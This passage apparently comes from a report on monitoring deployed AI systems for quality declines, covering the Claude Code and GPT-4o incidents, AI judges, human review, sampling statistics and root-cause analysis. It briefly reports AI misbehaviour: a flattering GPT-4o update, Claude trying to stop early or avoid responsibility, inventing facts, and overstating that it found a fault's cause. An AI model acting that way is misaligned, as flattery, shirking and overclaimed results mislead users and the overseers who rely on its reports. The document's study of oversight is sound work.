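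The analysis attributes the problem to shallower reasoning. Claude Code began hiding the model's reasoning in March, but each block of reasoning still carried a signature, a string of characters whose length tracked the length of the reasoning (a correlation of 0.97). From the signature lengths, the analysis estimates that the typical block was already 67% shorter by late February.

A script that caught Claude trying to stop early or avoid responsibility was triggered 173 times in 17 days after 8 March and never before. This is the most striking figure in the analysis but also one of the weakest, because the user wrote the script in response to that behaviour, adding each phrase after a specific incident. The earlier count may be zero partly because nothing was recording the behaviour then.

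Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News as bcherny. He said that the program now hid the reasoning from users but did not reduce it, and that a model reading the stored logs might wrongly conclude that the reasoning was gone. He attributed the fall in February to two deliberate changes. Opus 4.6 had arrived on 9 February with adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason, and the default effort had dropped in early March.

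Hidden reasoning could explain only some of the analysis's findings. The estimated length of the reasoning fell while it was still visible, and the number of files read for each edit does not depend on seeing the reasoning. But the logs come from one user's work, and that user went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to five to ten or more in March. Most of the first period also came before Opus 4.6, by Cherny's dates. A different model or different tasks could have changed how many files Claude read.

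In its postmortem, Anthropic confirmed the main complaint, that its own changes had made Claude Code worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* notes that the postmortem doesn't verify every claim in the analysis, but finds that the symptoms closely match Anthropic's three causes. The dates match less well. Claude was already reading only 2.8 files for each edit in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first of the three changes. The deleted-reasoning bug was live for only the last week of the logs, and Anthropic added the word limits two weeks after the logs ended. Only the lower default effort overlaps with much of the recorded decline, and it came too late to explain the February figure.

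Adaptive thinking might explain some of the rest, although the postmortem does not list it as a cause. In another reply, bcherny described reading five transcripts from a user whose sessions had all run at high effort. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. bcherny suggested switching adaptive thinking off. One user reported a huge improvement after doing so, but another still got poor results.

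The delay also damaged trust. Company executives first attributed the problems to deliberate changes made for users' benefit, and some customers felt "gaslit", according to *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic published its full explanation on 23 April, 50 days after the first change.

### Early reports and slow repairs

The seven changes in these cases stayed live for very different lengths of time:

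| Change | Began | Main fix or reversal | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | 28 April 2025 | 4 |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Corrupted text | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| Dropped tokens | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September 2025 | 9 to 18 |
| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
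| Deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| Word limits | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

OpenAI could act quickly because its update reached everyone within two days, the complaints had an obvious cause and the old version was ready to restore. The misrouting lasted a month because it affected few requests at first and engineers had to find it. The lower effort setting lasted even longer because Anthropic, although it knew exactly what it had changed, took a month to accept that users disliked it.

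Early complaints are hard to interpret because a fault that affects few sessions barely changes the total. Suppose a service handles 100,000 sessions a day and users complain about 1% of them, or 1,000. A fault then affects 800 sessions and raises their complaint rate to 10%. The total rises by only 72, to 1,072, which could easily occur on an ordinary day. But if the company can sort complaints by server, it will see that one group has ten times the normal rate.

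OpenAI built a system of this kind for Codex, its coding agent, in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), an account from the Codex team, describes a feedback command that let engineers trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. The engineers were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

### Complaints about models that have not changed

People also complain about models that have not changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. Visitors can choose the better answer, declare a tie or mark both as bad. All the votes analysed were on pairs of models with fixed versions.

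For the same pair of models, the share of votes marking both answers as bad rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose for all fourteen pairs that received many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The same voters became harsher over time, and new voters were harsher from their first vote. But in 2024 the stronger model in each pair kept winning the same share of the votes that picked a winner. People had apparently raised their standards for an acceptable answer without changing their minds about which model was better.

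The voting records did not include the text of the prompts, so people may have begun asking harder questions in ways that the researchers could not measure. But the rise remained after the researchers controlled for the prompts' language, content and estimated difficulty. Providers might also have altered some of the supposedly fixed models, but the rise also appeared in models with openly published weights.

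The study also suggests a way to tell rising standards from a real fault. The increase was gradual, and nearly all the models shared it. The researchers used votes on other models to estimate how harsh people were in general each month. Subtracting that estimate reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A provider could ask people to rate its reference version alongside the current one. People have probably become harder to please if ratings of both fall slowly together, but the provider has reason to look for a fault if only the current version's ratings fall.

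On 16 April 2026, a week before Anthropic published its findings on Claude Code, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported a theory that users had simply grown used to something that once felt magical. That may have been true of some people, but two of the three faults had already occurred by then, and the third began that day.

Companies have often concluded that complaints were unfounded. When users said in 2024 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had got worse, Anthropic found no widespread problem and said it had not changed the model or the software that ran it, The Decoder reported. Nobody outside the company could check this. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison found the confirmed faults of August 2025 notable because such complaints so often turn out to be wrong.

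OpenAI investigated Codex after users reported a decline in its performance since September 2025, although the company's own use and main product statistics showed nothing unusual. Tibo reports that engineers removed over 60 optional settings, tested each type of hardware and compared versions of the program. They found no large fault, only small problems, including slightly worse results on some older hardware and a bug that made the model switch languages in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. They also found that people were using Codex with more complicated sets of tools, which can make it perform less well.

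But the investigation, though careful, had missed a real fault. In January 2026, a user discovered that a version of Codex released on 1 October had been removing settings that other programs use to find fast mathematical software. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by johnzfitch, reports that one calculation took 11 times as long as a result, and that some work meant for graphics chips could slow down far more. OpenAI merged a fix the day after the user reported the cause, and thanked the user in its release notes. The bug affected only certain computer setups, so it can't explain all the complaints.

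Automated tests can also raise false alarms, even during a real decline. In April 2026, a widely shared benchmark comparison seemed to show that Opus 4.6 had become much worse. According to VentureBeat, the researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the earlier score came from six tasks and the later one from 30. On the six tasks that both runs included, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%, which could easily be chance. People who cited the benchmark were right that Claude Code had declined, but the benchmark was poor evidence for it.

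### Why published cases are a biased sample

Companies rarely publish accounts of faults that their tests caught before release. They usually explain a failure because customers have noticed it, so public cases will nearly always show people succeeding where tests failed. Suppose a company's tests catch 95 of 100 faults in a year, and the company writes about three of the five that reach users. Someone who read only those three accounts could wrongly conclude that the tests never work.

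Later public cases have the same bias. In May 2026, users in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded* complained that the model was no longer as capable as in its first days, and a reply said that OpenAI had released a fix. According to posts quoted in aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, Codex's lead said on 15 May that the team was investigating such reports, and the next day that it had fixed two issues that could explain them. Users again noticed first, but this case doesn't show how many faults OpenAI's tests had caught.

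Microsoft's internal records give a fairer picture. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed incidents that the company recorded between June 2020 and February 2024. People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, and automated monitors detected the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%. The monitors for generative AI also had a higher false-alarm rate, at 11.0% compared with 3.8% for the other services.

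Automated monitoring therefore found most of the recorded incidents, which the public cases alone would not suggest. But many of these incidents were different from the faults in the three cases. One of Microsoft's monitors, for example, raised an alarm when more than 4% of calls to a service failed within an hour. Software can count failed calls much more easily than it can recognise flattery or a badly planned edit. Among the serious incidents that the researchers studied closely, 14.5% involved invalid output from a model, and they note that users often reported such problems.

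The 38.3% may also be too high for current practice. Nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other services. But today's agents work for longer and can fail in more complicated ways than the models Microsoft was running in early 2024.

There are few clear public examples of an automated monitor being the first to find a decline in quality. Stability Monitor detected the move to new hardware at Parasail, described earlier, but nobody showed that the answers had got worse. In early 2026, *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*, a post by qwesr123, reported that an independent tracker had found a statistically significant fall of about 4% in Claude Code's accuracy over a month. The post gave no cause, and it predated all three changes that Anthropic later confirmed.

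Neither public accounts nor internal records can include faults that nobody noticed. One user quoted by InfoQ said that a drop in quality is obvious to someone working with Claude Code directly but may go unnoticed in an automated process until three tasks later.

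## Dividing detection between automated checks and people

Microsoft's monitors detected most of the company's recorded incidents, but in the published cases users noticed the faults first. A team that can't have people read every output has to decide which checks to automate, which to give to people, and how to measure what both miss.

### The case for each arrangement

Volume is the main reason to automate nearly every check. If a system produces 10,000 outputs a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one, checking them all takes 42 people working eight hours a day. *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis* (Macnamara, 2026) discusses a test in which eight language models took less than an hour to extract hundreds of thousands of data points from research papers, which would take one person more than 6,500 hours. The models' accuracy ranged from high to low depending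 on what they were extracting.

AI can also be more accurate than the people a company can hire. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked crowd workers and an AI system with a search engine to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several workers.

The argument for keeping people in every consequential check is that AI models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gave 3,957 questions with known answers to Claude Sonnet, Gemini and panels of three crowd workers. Some questions asked whether an agent's plan was unsafe, and others whether a model was lying. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.60, compared with about 0.41 between people's errors and a model's, where 0 means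 unrelated and 1 means identical. On 12.7% of the questions, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong. A second AI judge would therefore catch fewer of the first one's mistakes than a panel of people, even if the people were no more accurate overall.

The remaining option is to give each part of the work to either the AI or a person, depending on which does it better. To do this, the team needs a way to tell which is more likely to be right about a particular output before anyone knows the correct answer.

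### How closely AI judges match experts

Most outputs of a working system are acceptable, which can make a poor judge look good. If experts find faults in 8% of outputs, a judge that never flags anything agrees with them 92% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The judge that never flags anything scores 0, and a perfect judge scores 1.

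*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies. In those that compared AI judges with experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied a lot between tasks. Results in law also vary. *AppellateGen* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.452 between an AI judge and four legal experts on 50 cases. The paper calls this substantial, although researchers usually call values between 0.4 and 0.6 moderate. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), most models reached only fair agreement with one expert on 30 documents, and their judgements of the same document were often inconsistent.

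*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) describes a study in which specialists, and then leading models, compared AI tools' answers to doctors' real questions. The models generally agreed with the specialists about which tool was best but ranked the others differently. The average correlation with the specialists was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8. A jury of several models had a correlation of −0.067, so adding judges does not reliably cancel out their errors. However, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which a panel of small models from different families matched people's judgements better than one large model did.

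Low agreement between AI judges and experts is partly due to experts disagreeing with one another. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), an AI judge and an individual expert preferred the same research report 68% of the time, while two experts agreed only 58% of the time, though the test used just ten pairs of reports. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) similarly found that AI judges agreed with five experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. A team should measure how often its own reviewers agree before it treats their disagreement with the judge as the judge's error.

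AI judges that correlate similarly well with people can still give very different scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 Portuguese essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The models' correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on average. A rule that flags every score below 600 would therefore flag far more essays with the harshest judge than with the most lenient. Sunkavalli found that adjusting a judge's scores to match 30 to 100 essays graded by people removed most of the error that such an adjustment can remove. Averaging several scores from the same judge made the results more stable but no more accurate.

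AI judges also have known biases. Li and colleagues list preferences for the first of two answers, longer answers, fluent answers with weak reasoning, and answers from related models. Testers can reduce these biases by randomising the order, hiding which model wrote each answer and controlling for length. It also seems wise to choose a judge from a different model family than the system it grades.

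### When the judge changes

The judge is often a third-party model, so its provider can change it. Scores may then rise or fall even if the system under test stays the same.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, replaced three openly published judges with their next versions and had the old and new ones score the same research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, although people often expect newer judges to be harsher. The new Mistral model gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, though it still wrote a specific comment on each one. If a team had used these scores to select the best 30% of proposals, 59% of its selection would have changed.

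The right response depends on how the scores changed. If the new judge is harsher or more lenient but ranks outputs in the same order, the team can adjust the scores. If the order has changed, no adjustment will restore it, and the new judge must score the old outputs again. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, the team shouldn't use it for that task. Zhang and Yang propose making about 200 trial calls on items of known quality to identify which case applies before the new judge scores anything important. They set the thresholds for this check after seeing some of their data, but the check also gave the expected diagnosis on two later pairs of models.

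Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges, and the scores shifted every time, by up to 133 points. Rescoring the same 20 essays would have revealed four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays.

A falling score on a dashboard may mean that the system got worse or that the judge got harsher. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, separates these explanations with a fixed set of outputs that people have already scored. At regular intervals, the current judge scores one of these again, and software tracks

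gap = judge's score − human score.

The outputs and their human scores never change, so a lasting change in the gap must come from the judge. A betting test like those described earlier raises an alarm when the gap shifts. If that alarm comes before the alarm about the system, or within a set number of outputs after it, the team attributes the system alarm to a change in the judge.

In Li's experiments, this method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs in which one Gemini model replaced another. When the judge received stricter instructions, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs. The common practice of repeating an ordinary 5% test after every new score raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. Li's method can fail if the judge rescores the fixed set too rarely, because the alarm about the system may come first. It also identifies the judge as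 the cause when both the judge and the system have changed, so the team should test the system again with a judge it trusts.

A fixed set can't reveal every problem with a judge. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can lose agreement with people when users' behaviour or the company's policies change. The gap on old outputs then stays the same, so only new human checks of current outputs will show the problem. Rewriting the judge's instructions may correct the new errors but cause others on cases the judge used to handle well, so the team should test the revised judge on old and new cases.

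### Why people miss faults

People tend to get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch for them. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Someone reading AI outputs that are nearly all acceptable has a similar task, although reading is more varied than watching a dial.

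False alarms cause alert fatigue, in which people stop taking alerts seriously. The problem can get worse as the system improves. Suppose an automated judge flags 90% of faulty outputs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If 10% of outputs are faulty, two in three flags are correct. If engineers improve the system until only 0.5% are faulty, just one in twelve is correct. The judge's error rates haven't changed, but most of the flagged outputs that people review are now good.

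Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly. Jain and colleagues tested this on sentences their AI system was unsure about. They showed different groups of workers different parts of the system's work. Workers who saw its reasoning and verdict did better than unaided workers when the AI was right but significantly worse when it was wrong. Workers who saw only its search results and quotations were right 79% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 71% for unaided workers. When the AI was wrong, those who saw only the search results and quotations did about as well as unaided workers.

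Shi and colleagues found a similar effect when they showed people three possible answers from Sonnet in random order. Unaided panels were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, but panels shown these answers were right on only 20.6%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, because the panels with help were right more often when Sonnet was right. A team that measured only overall accuracy would have missed that its reviewers had become much worse at catching the AI's mistakes. The researchers did not treat the comparison as proof that the help caused the drop.

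People may also lose skill, or at least concentration, when they get used to AI help. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to spot growths in the bowel and used it in only some examinations. In examinations without AI, doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

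The study compared 795 earlier examinations with 648 later ones, and the two groups of patients differed in sex and use of sedation. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but others may remain. They also did not report how long doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. Three months seems a short time to lose a skill built over decades, so a change in attention may be more likely. Zhou mentions an earlier experiment in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the screen when AI was on. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected over-reliance.

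The doctors may still have been right to use AI. Zhou also cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. The possible loss of unaided skill matters when the AI is unavailable or wrong, which is also when a monitoring team most needs its reviewers. Regular unaided work may help, since Jain and colleagues found that individual workers' unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round of experiments to 82.7% in a later one.

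### Results of combining people and AI

The largest reviews found that people with AI help usually do better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.23 below the better of the two.

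The result of combining people and AI depended on which was better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with AI 69%. When the same researchers asked people to identify birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with AI 90%. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the review. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

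The comparison is demanding because researchers identify the better performer after the experiment, and choosing the higher of two noisy scores makes it look slightly better than it is. A company may not know in advance whether people or AI will do better. Newer research still found an average loss. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 review found no clear effect either way among its studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have suggested that the problem was fading. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.35 below the better of people alone and AI alone in the 171 results that allowed this comparison.

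The 2026 review found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task, but it couldn't establish whether dividing the work caused the difference. AI agents also did most of the paper searches and data extraction for the review, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

Jain and colleagues show how a division can work. They accepted the AI's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62% and gave people the other 280 sentences. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. The improvement on all 1,918 sentences was therefore

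(280 / 1,918) × (71.3% − 60.5%) ≈ 1.6 points,

which raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. When people could also see the AI's search results and quotations, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, which probably makes these figures slightly optimistic. In a later round, when the workers had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

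The method depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried it on a wider range of questions with GPT-5-mini. Accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference the study was far too small to confirm. On questions about detecting deception, the model's confidence did not predict whether it was right. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of data, confidence measure and human help. Even with the best rule for each, chosen after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better source alone. A perfect rule for choosing between Sonnet and people would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%.

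Another approach is to pool independent opinions from people and AI instead of choosing between them. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI were more accurate than either alone, because people and AI made different errors. Pooling takes a lot of work for routine monitoring, since somebody has to examine every case, but it may be practical for the few decisions that could cause serious harm.

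These results weaken the case for having a person review every AI check. A reviewer who has already seen the AI's verdict is not an independent check, and may make the final verdicts less accurate than those of a good AI alone. Automating nearly everything is easier to justify where the AI is clearly more accurate than the available reviewers, but the team can only know that if people keep checking some of its work. Dividing the work seems the best of the three options, as long as the team does not use an untested confidence score to decide which cases people see. Most of these experiments used crowd workers, and some used small or older models, so a team with expert reviewers or a newer AI judge should repeat the comparison on its own cases.

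### Checking flagged and unflagged outputs

A workable arrangement is to run automated checks on every output and have people review the ones flagged, plus a random sample of the rest. At the prices in Li's *Who Drifted*, a strong AI judge could grade 10,000 outputs for about $16 and a cheap one for about $2. Simple software can check formats and catch failed calls for even less.

Reviewers should record their own verdict before they see the automated judge's. If flagged and unflagged outputs arrive in one queue, reviewers can't tell from the queue which ones the judge flagged. They also get practice on ordinary outputs, and the flagged ones keep faults common enough that reviewers continue to expect them.

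Without the random sample, nobody can tell how many faults the judge misses. Suppose an AI judge flags 600 of 10,000 outputs, or 6%. People also check a random 400 of the 10,000, with these results:

| | People find a fault | People find no fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Judge does not flag it | 14 | 362 | 376 |
| Total | 32 | 368 | 400 |

The judge missed 14 of the 32 faults. Reviewers who saw only flagged outputs would not have seen these misses, and might have concluded that the judge was good because 75% of its flags were right (18 of 24). If 14 in every 376 unflagged outputs are faulty, the 9,400 unflagged outputs contain about 350 faults that nobody would have seen, with a wide 95% interval of about 170 to 530. An agreement figure alone would not have revealed this problem either, because the judge and the people agreed on 95% of the outputs.

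If people already review all 600 flagged outputs, the random sample can come entirely from the unflagged ones. Checking 400 of those would bring the total to 1,000 human checks. The team would expect to find about 465 faults, compared with 80 from checking 1,000 outputs at random, and would estimate the overall fault rate about as precisely.

The sample has to be random. Reviewers who choose outputs that look interesting will find more faults, but they can't use them to calculate how often faults occur. A small random sample will also miss most very rare faults, so the team still needs users' reports and tests aimed at the worst failures.

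### Prediction-powered inference

The judge graded all 10,000 outputs, and people, who make fewer mistakes, checked 400 of them. Prediction-powered inference combines the two sets of grades using the correction described earlier for live data. The judge flagged 6% of all the outputs and 6% of the 400, while people found faults in 8% of the 400, so the corrected estimate is 6% + (8% − 6%) = 8%.

The estimate equals the people's figure here because the judge flagged 6% of outputs in both the sample and the full set. If it had flagged 7% of the full set, the sample would probably have contained slightly fewer faulty outputs than usual, and the estimate would have risen to 9%.

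The main benefit is a smaller margin of error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for the variance, which in slightly different symbols is

p(1 − p)/N + (d − b²)/n.

Here p is the share of outputs that the judge flags, N is the number it grades, n is the number people check, d is the share on which the judge and the people disagree, and b is the difference between their fault rates. In the example, they disagree on 6 + 14 = 20 of 400 outputs, so d is 0.05 and b is 0.02. The variance is

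0.06 × 0.94 / 10,000 + (0.05 − 0.0004) / 400 ≈ 0.00013.

The square root of this variance is 1.14 percentage points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 2.2 points. With the human labels alone, the variance would be 0.08 × 0.92 / 400 and the margin 2.7 points. Without the judge, people would have to check about 570 outputs to reach 2.2 points, about 170 more than with it.

The gain depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. In this table, people always find 32 faults and the judge always flags 24 outputs:

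| Faults that both find | Outputs on which they disagree | Margin with the judge | Human checks needed for the same margin without the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 8 | 1.4 points | 1,350 |
| 18 | 20 | 2.2 points | 570 |
| 14 | 28 | 2.6 points | 410 |
| 8 | 40 | 3.1 points | 290 |

When the judge and the people find only 14 of the same faults, the gain nearly disappears. When they share only 8, using the judge in this way makes the estimate worse than the people's labels alone. The team can prevent that by giving the judge's figures less weight, as Zhang and colleagues do in their monitoring method. With the best weight, the margin in the last row would be 2.6 points, slightly narrower than with no judge.

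The gain is also smaller when faults are rare. The judge in the example wrongly flags about 1.6% of good outputs. If only 0.5% of outputs were faulty, its false flags would outnumber the real faults by more than three to one, and the unweighted estimate would be much less precise than one based on the human labels alone. The method also gains little if the judge has graded few outputs beyond those that people checked.

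The correction is especially useful for comparing two versions of a system, since a judge's bias may favour one of them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives an invented example of a student who tests whether a plain-writing mode improves an AI tool's feedback. The judge scores long answers higher, and the new mode makes answers shorter. The judge's scores show no measurable effect, but correcting them with a sample of human labels shows that the new mode helps. The student doesn't have to know that the judge is biased towards length, because the human labels show how far its scores are off for each version.

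The corrected estimate can still be wrong in two ways. If the judge changes after grading the 400 outputs but before grading the rest, the correction will reflect the old judge's errors. If people miss faults, the estimate will be too low no matter how many outputs the judge grades.

### Planting known faults

A team can measure how many faults people miss by planting some in the outputs they review. Airport security does this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. A monitoring team can take good outputs and introduce a wrong figure, an unsafe instruction or an invented source, or it can reuse faulty outputs from past incidents. An expert should confirm that each one is faulty. The team also needs to include outputs known to be good, because otherwise a reviewer who flagged everything would get a perfect score.

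The planted outputs should all go to the judge and also directly to reviewers. If reviewers see only the outputs that the judge flags, the team learns nothing about how people handle the faults it misses. Reviewers should know that some outputs are planted but not which ones. The software must keep these outputs away from users and leave them out of the fault-rate statistics.

Suppose the team plants 100 faults. People find 80 and the automated judge finds 60, with 55 found by both. If their errors were unrelated, they would both miss about 8 faults (20% × 40% of 100). Here they both miss 15, so they tend to miss the same faults. If people reviewed only the outputs the judge flagged, they would confirm 55 faults instead of finding 80, because the judge would have missed the other 25.

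The team can use the reviewers' result to correct the earlier estimate. If reviewers find 80% of real faults and never flag good outputs, the 8% they found implies a true rate of about 10%. If the 80% was measured with 100 planted faults, it has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 11%. This range doesn't include the uncertainty in the 8%.

The correction will be too small if planted faults are easier to find than real ones. Items that researchers choose for a test can give different results from ordinary ones. Zhang and Yang found that a new version of the Gemma model was harsher than the old one by 0.30 standard deviations on their chosen items but by only 0.11 on the wider set of proposals, where the difference could have been due to chance. Known answers can also be wrong. Shi and colleagues accepted collections in which as few as 90%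 of the answers were correct, because better ones are hard to find.

Planting too many faults can also make reviewers look better than they are, because people search more carefully when they expect to find something. If real faults affect 1% of outputs, a queue with planted faults in 20% of outputs will not measure how reviewers perform on a normal day. Adding two planted faults a day to each of ten reviewers' queues would produce 100 results in a working week without changing the work much. Judging an individual reviewer would take longer, because each one would need ten weeks to see 100 planted faults.

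The team can also use this set as the fixed set for detecting changes in the judge. Reviewers will start to recognise the planted faults, so the team should keep some in reserve and add new ones from each confirmed incident. Planted faults only measure how well people and judges find the kinds of fault somebody has already thought of, so the team still needs the random sample to find the others.

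## Resolving a detected problem, and who decides

Once a check or a person finds a possible fault, somebody has to confirm that it is real, stop it from doing more harm and repair it. Software can help with every step, but each also involves a judgement that a person should make.

| Step | What software can do | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the fault | Rerun the failing cases several times on the current and reference versions | Judge whether an output is wrong when no correct answer is on record |
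| Measure its reach | Count similar outputs in the logs by version, server, language and customer | Decide what counts as similar and which harm is worst |
| Limit the harm | Pause a release, switch off a feature or restore the old version | Weigh the cost of stopping against the cost of carrying on |
| Find the cause | List recent changes and test the system without each one | Tell a cause from a coincidence |
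| Repair | Draft a fix and run the existing tests on it | Decide whether its side effects are acceptable |
| Verify | Rerun the failing cases and watch live traffic | Read a sample of the new outputs |
| Inform users | Find out who received faulty outputs | Decide what to tell them and who needs help |
| Add a test | Run the failing cases on every later version | Confirm the correct answers |

A team should usually limit the harm before looking for the cause, which can take weeks to find. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, advises rolling back a suspected change if that is easy, then checking whether the errors fall. Before rolling back, the team should save the faulty version with its logs and memory, because the rollback may destroy this evidence.

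A repair doesn't correct earlier outputs. If an accounting assistant miscalculated tax for two weeks, its customers need to know which returns to check. The law may also set a deadline for reporting the fault.

### Finding the cause

The quickest way to find the cause is to check a log of changes for those made around the time the problem started. Palcuie's team keeps a log of major changes across the company. Given the time of an incident, Claude can list the changes made around then and read the relevant code. However, it tends to say it has found the cause when it has found only several possible causes.

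Matching a fall in quality to a logged change works badly when changes overlap. If a company makes 20 changes a day and can date the fall only to within three days, it has 60 changes to check. A fault may also start small and become noticeable only when a later, harmless change sends more traffic to it, as happened at Anthropic in August 2025. Engineers using the log would then suspect the wrong change. And if two faults start on the same day, fixing one may leave so many complaints that engineers think the fix failed.

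Reverting changes gives stronger evidence than matching dates. Engineers can revert them one at a time, or save work by halving the list. With 64 changes and one culprit, they revert the latest 32, test the system, and repeat the process on whichever half contains the fault. This takes six tests, but one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half. If each test has 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, and the fault is present in three of the six, the chance that all six are right is only

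0.8³ × 0.95³ ≈ 44%.

Testing on saved cases that fail nearly every time makes each result much more reliable.

Reverting single changes can also miss faults that have more than one cause. If either of two changes is enough to produce the fault, reverting only one has no visible effect. The team can instead start from the old version and add the changes one by one. If a fault appears only when two changes combine, the team may have to test pairs, and 20 changes make 190 pairs.

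Replaying saved inputs on the old and new versions shows whether a change in results came from the system or from the work it was given. Suppose accuracy fell from 90% in March to 84% in May. If the March version scores 85% on May's inputs, the new version accounts for about one point of the fall. Harder inputs or changed correct answers account for the other five. To replay an agent's work, the team also needs the documents and tool results that the agent saw at the time. A replay on a test machine may miss faults that occur only on particular live servers.

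If a long system prompt may have caused the problem, engineers can test the effect of removing each line separately, which is how Anthropic found that word limits in the prompt were harming Claude Code. For a 40-line prompt and 870 test items, this takes 34,800 answers, plus 870 for the full prompt. At a 5% false-alarm rate, about two harmless lines will seem to matter, so the team should retest any suspicious line on new items.

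### How well AI agents diagnose faults

AI agents can do much of this searching. Most benchmarks test them on microservices, small programs that each do one job and call one another over a network. OpenRCA, for example, contains 335 real failures. The agent searches records of the system's activity to find which component failed, when and why. In the original tests, the best model solved about 11% of the cases, according to *Beyond Microservices* (2026).

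Scores have risen since, but they depend heavily on what people tell the agent. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, cite an agent that solved between 34% and 47% of cases in OpenRCA's three collections when given written rules about how faults show up in the data. Without the rules, it solved between 10% and 16%. In their own experiment, rules derived from past failures on one group of servers raised the share of cases solved on another group from 14.1% to 35.9%.

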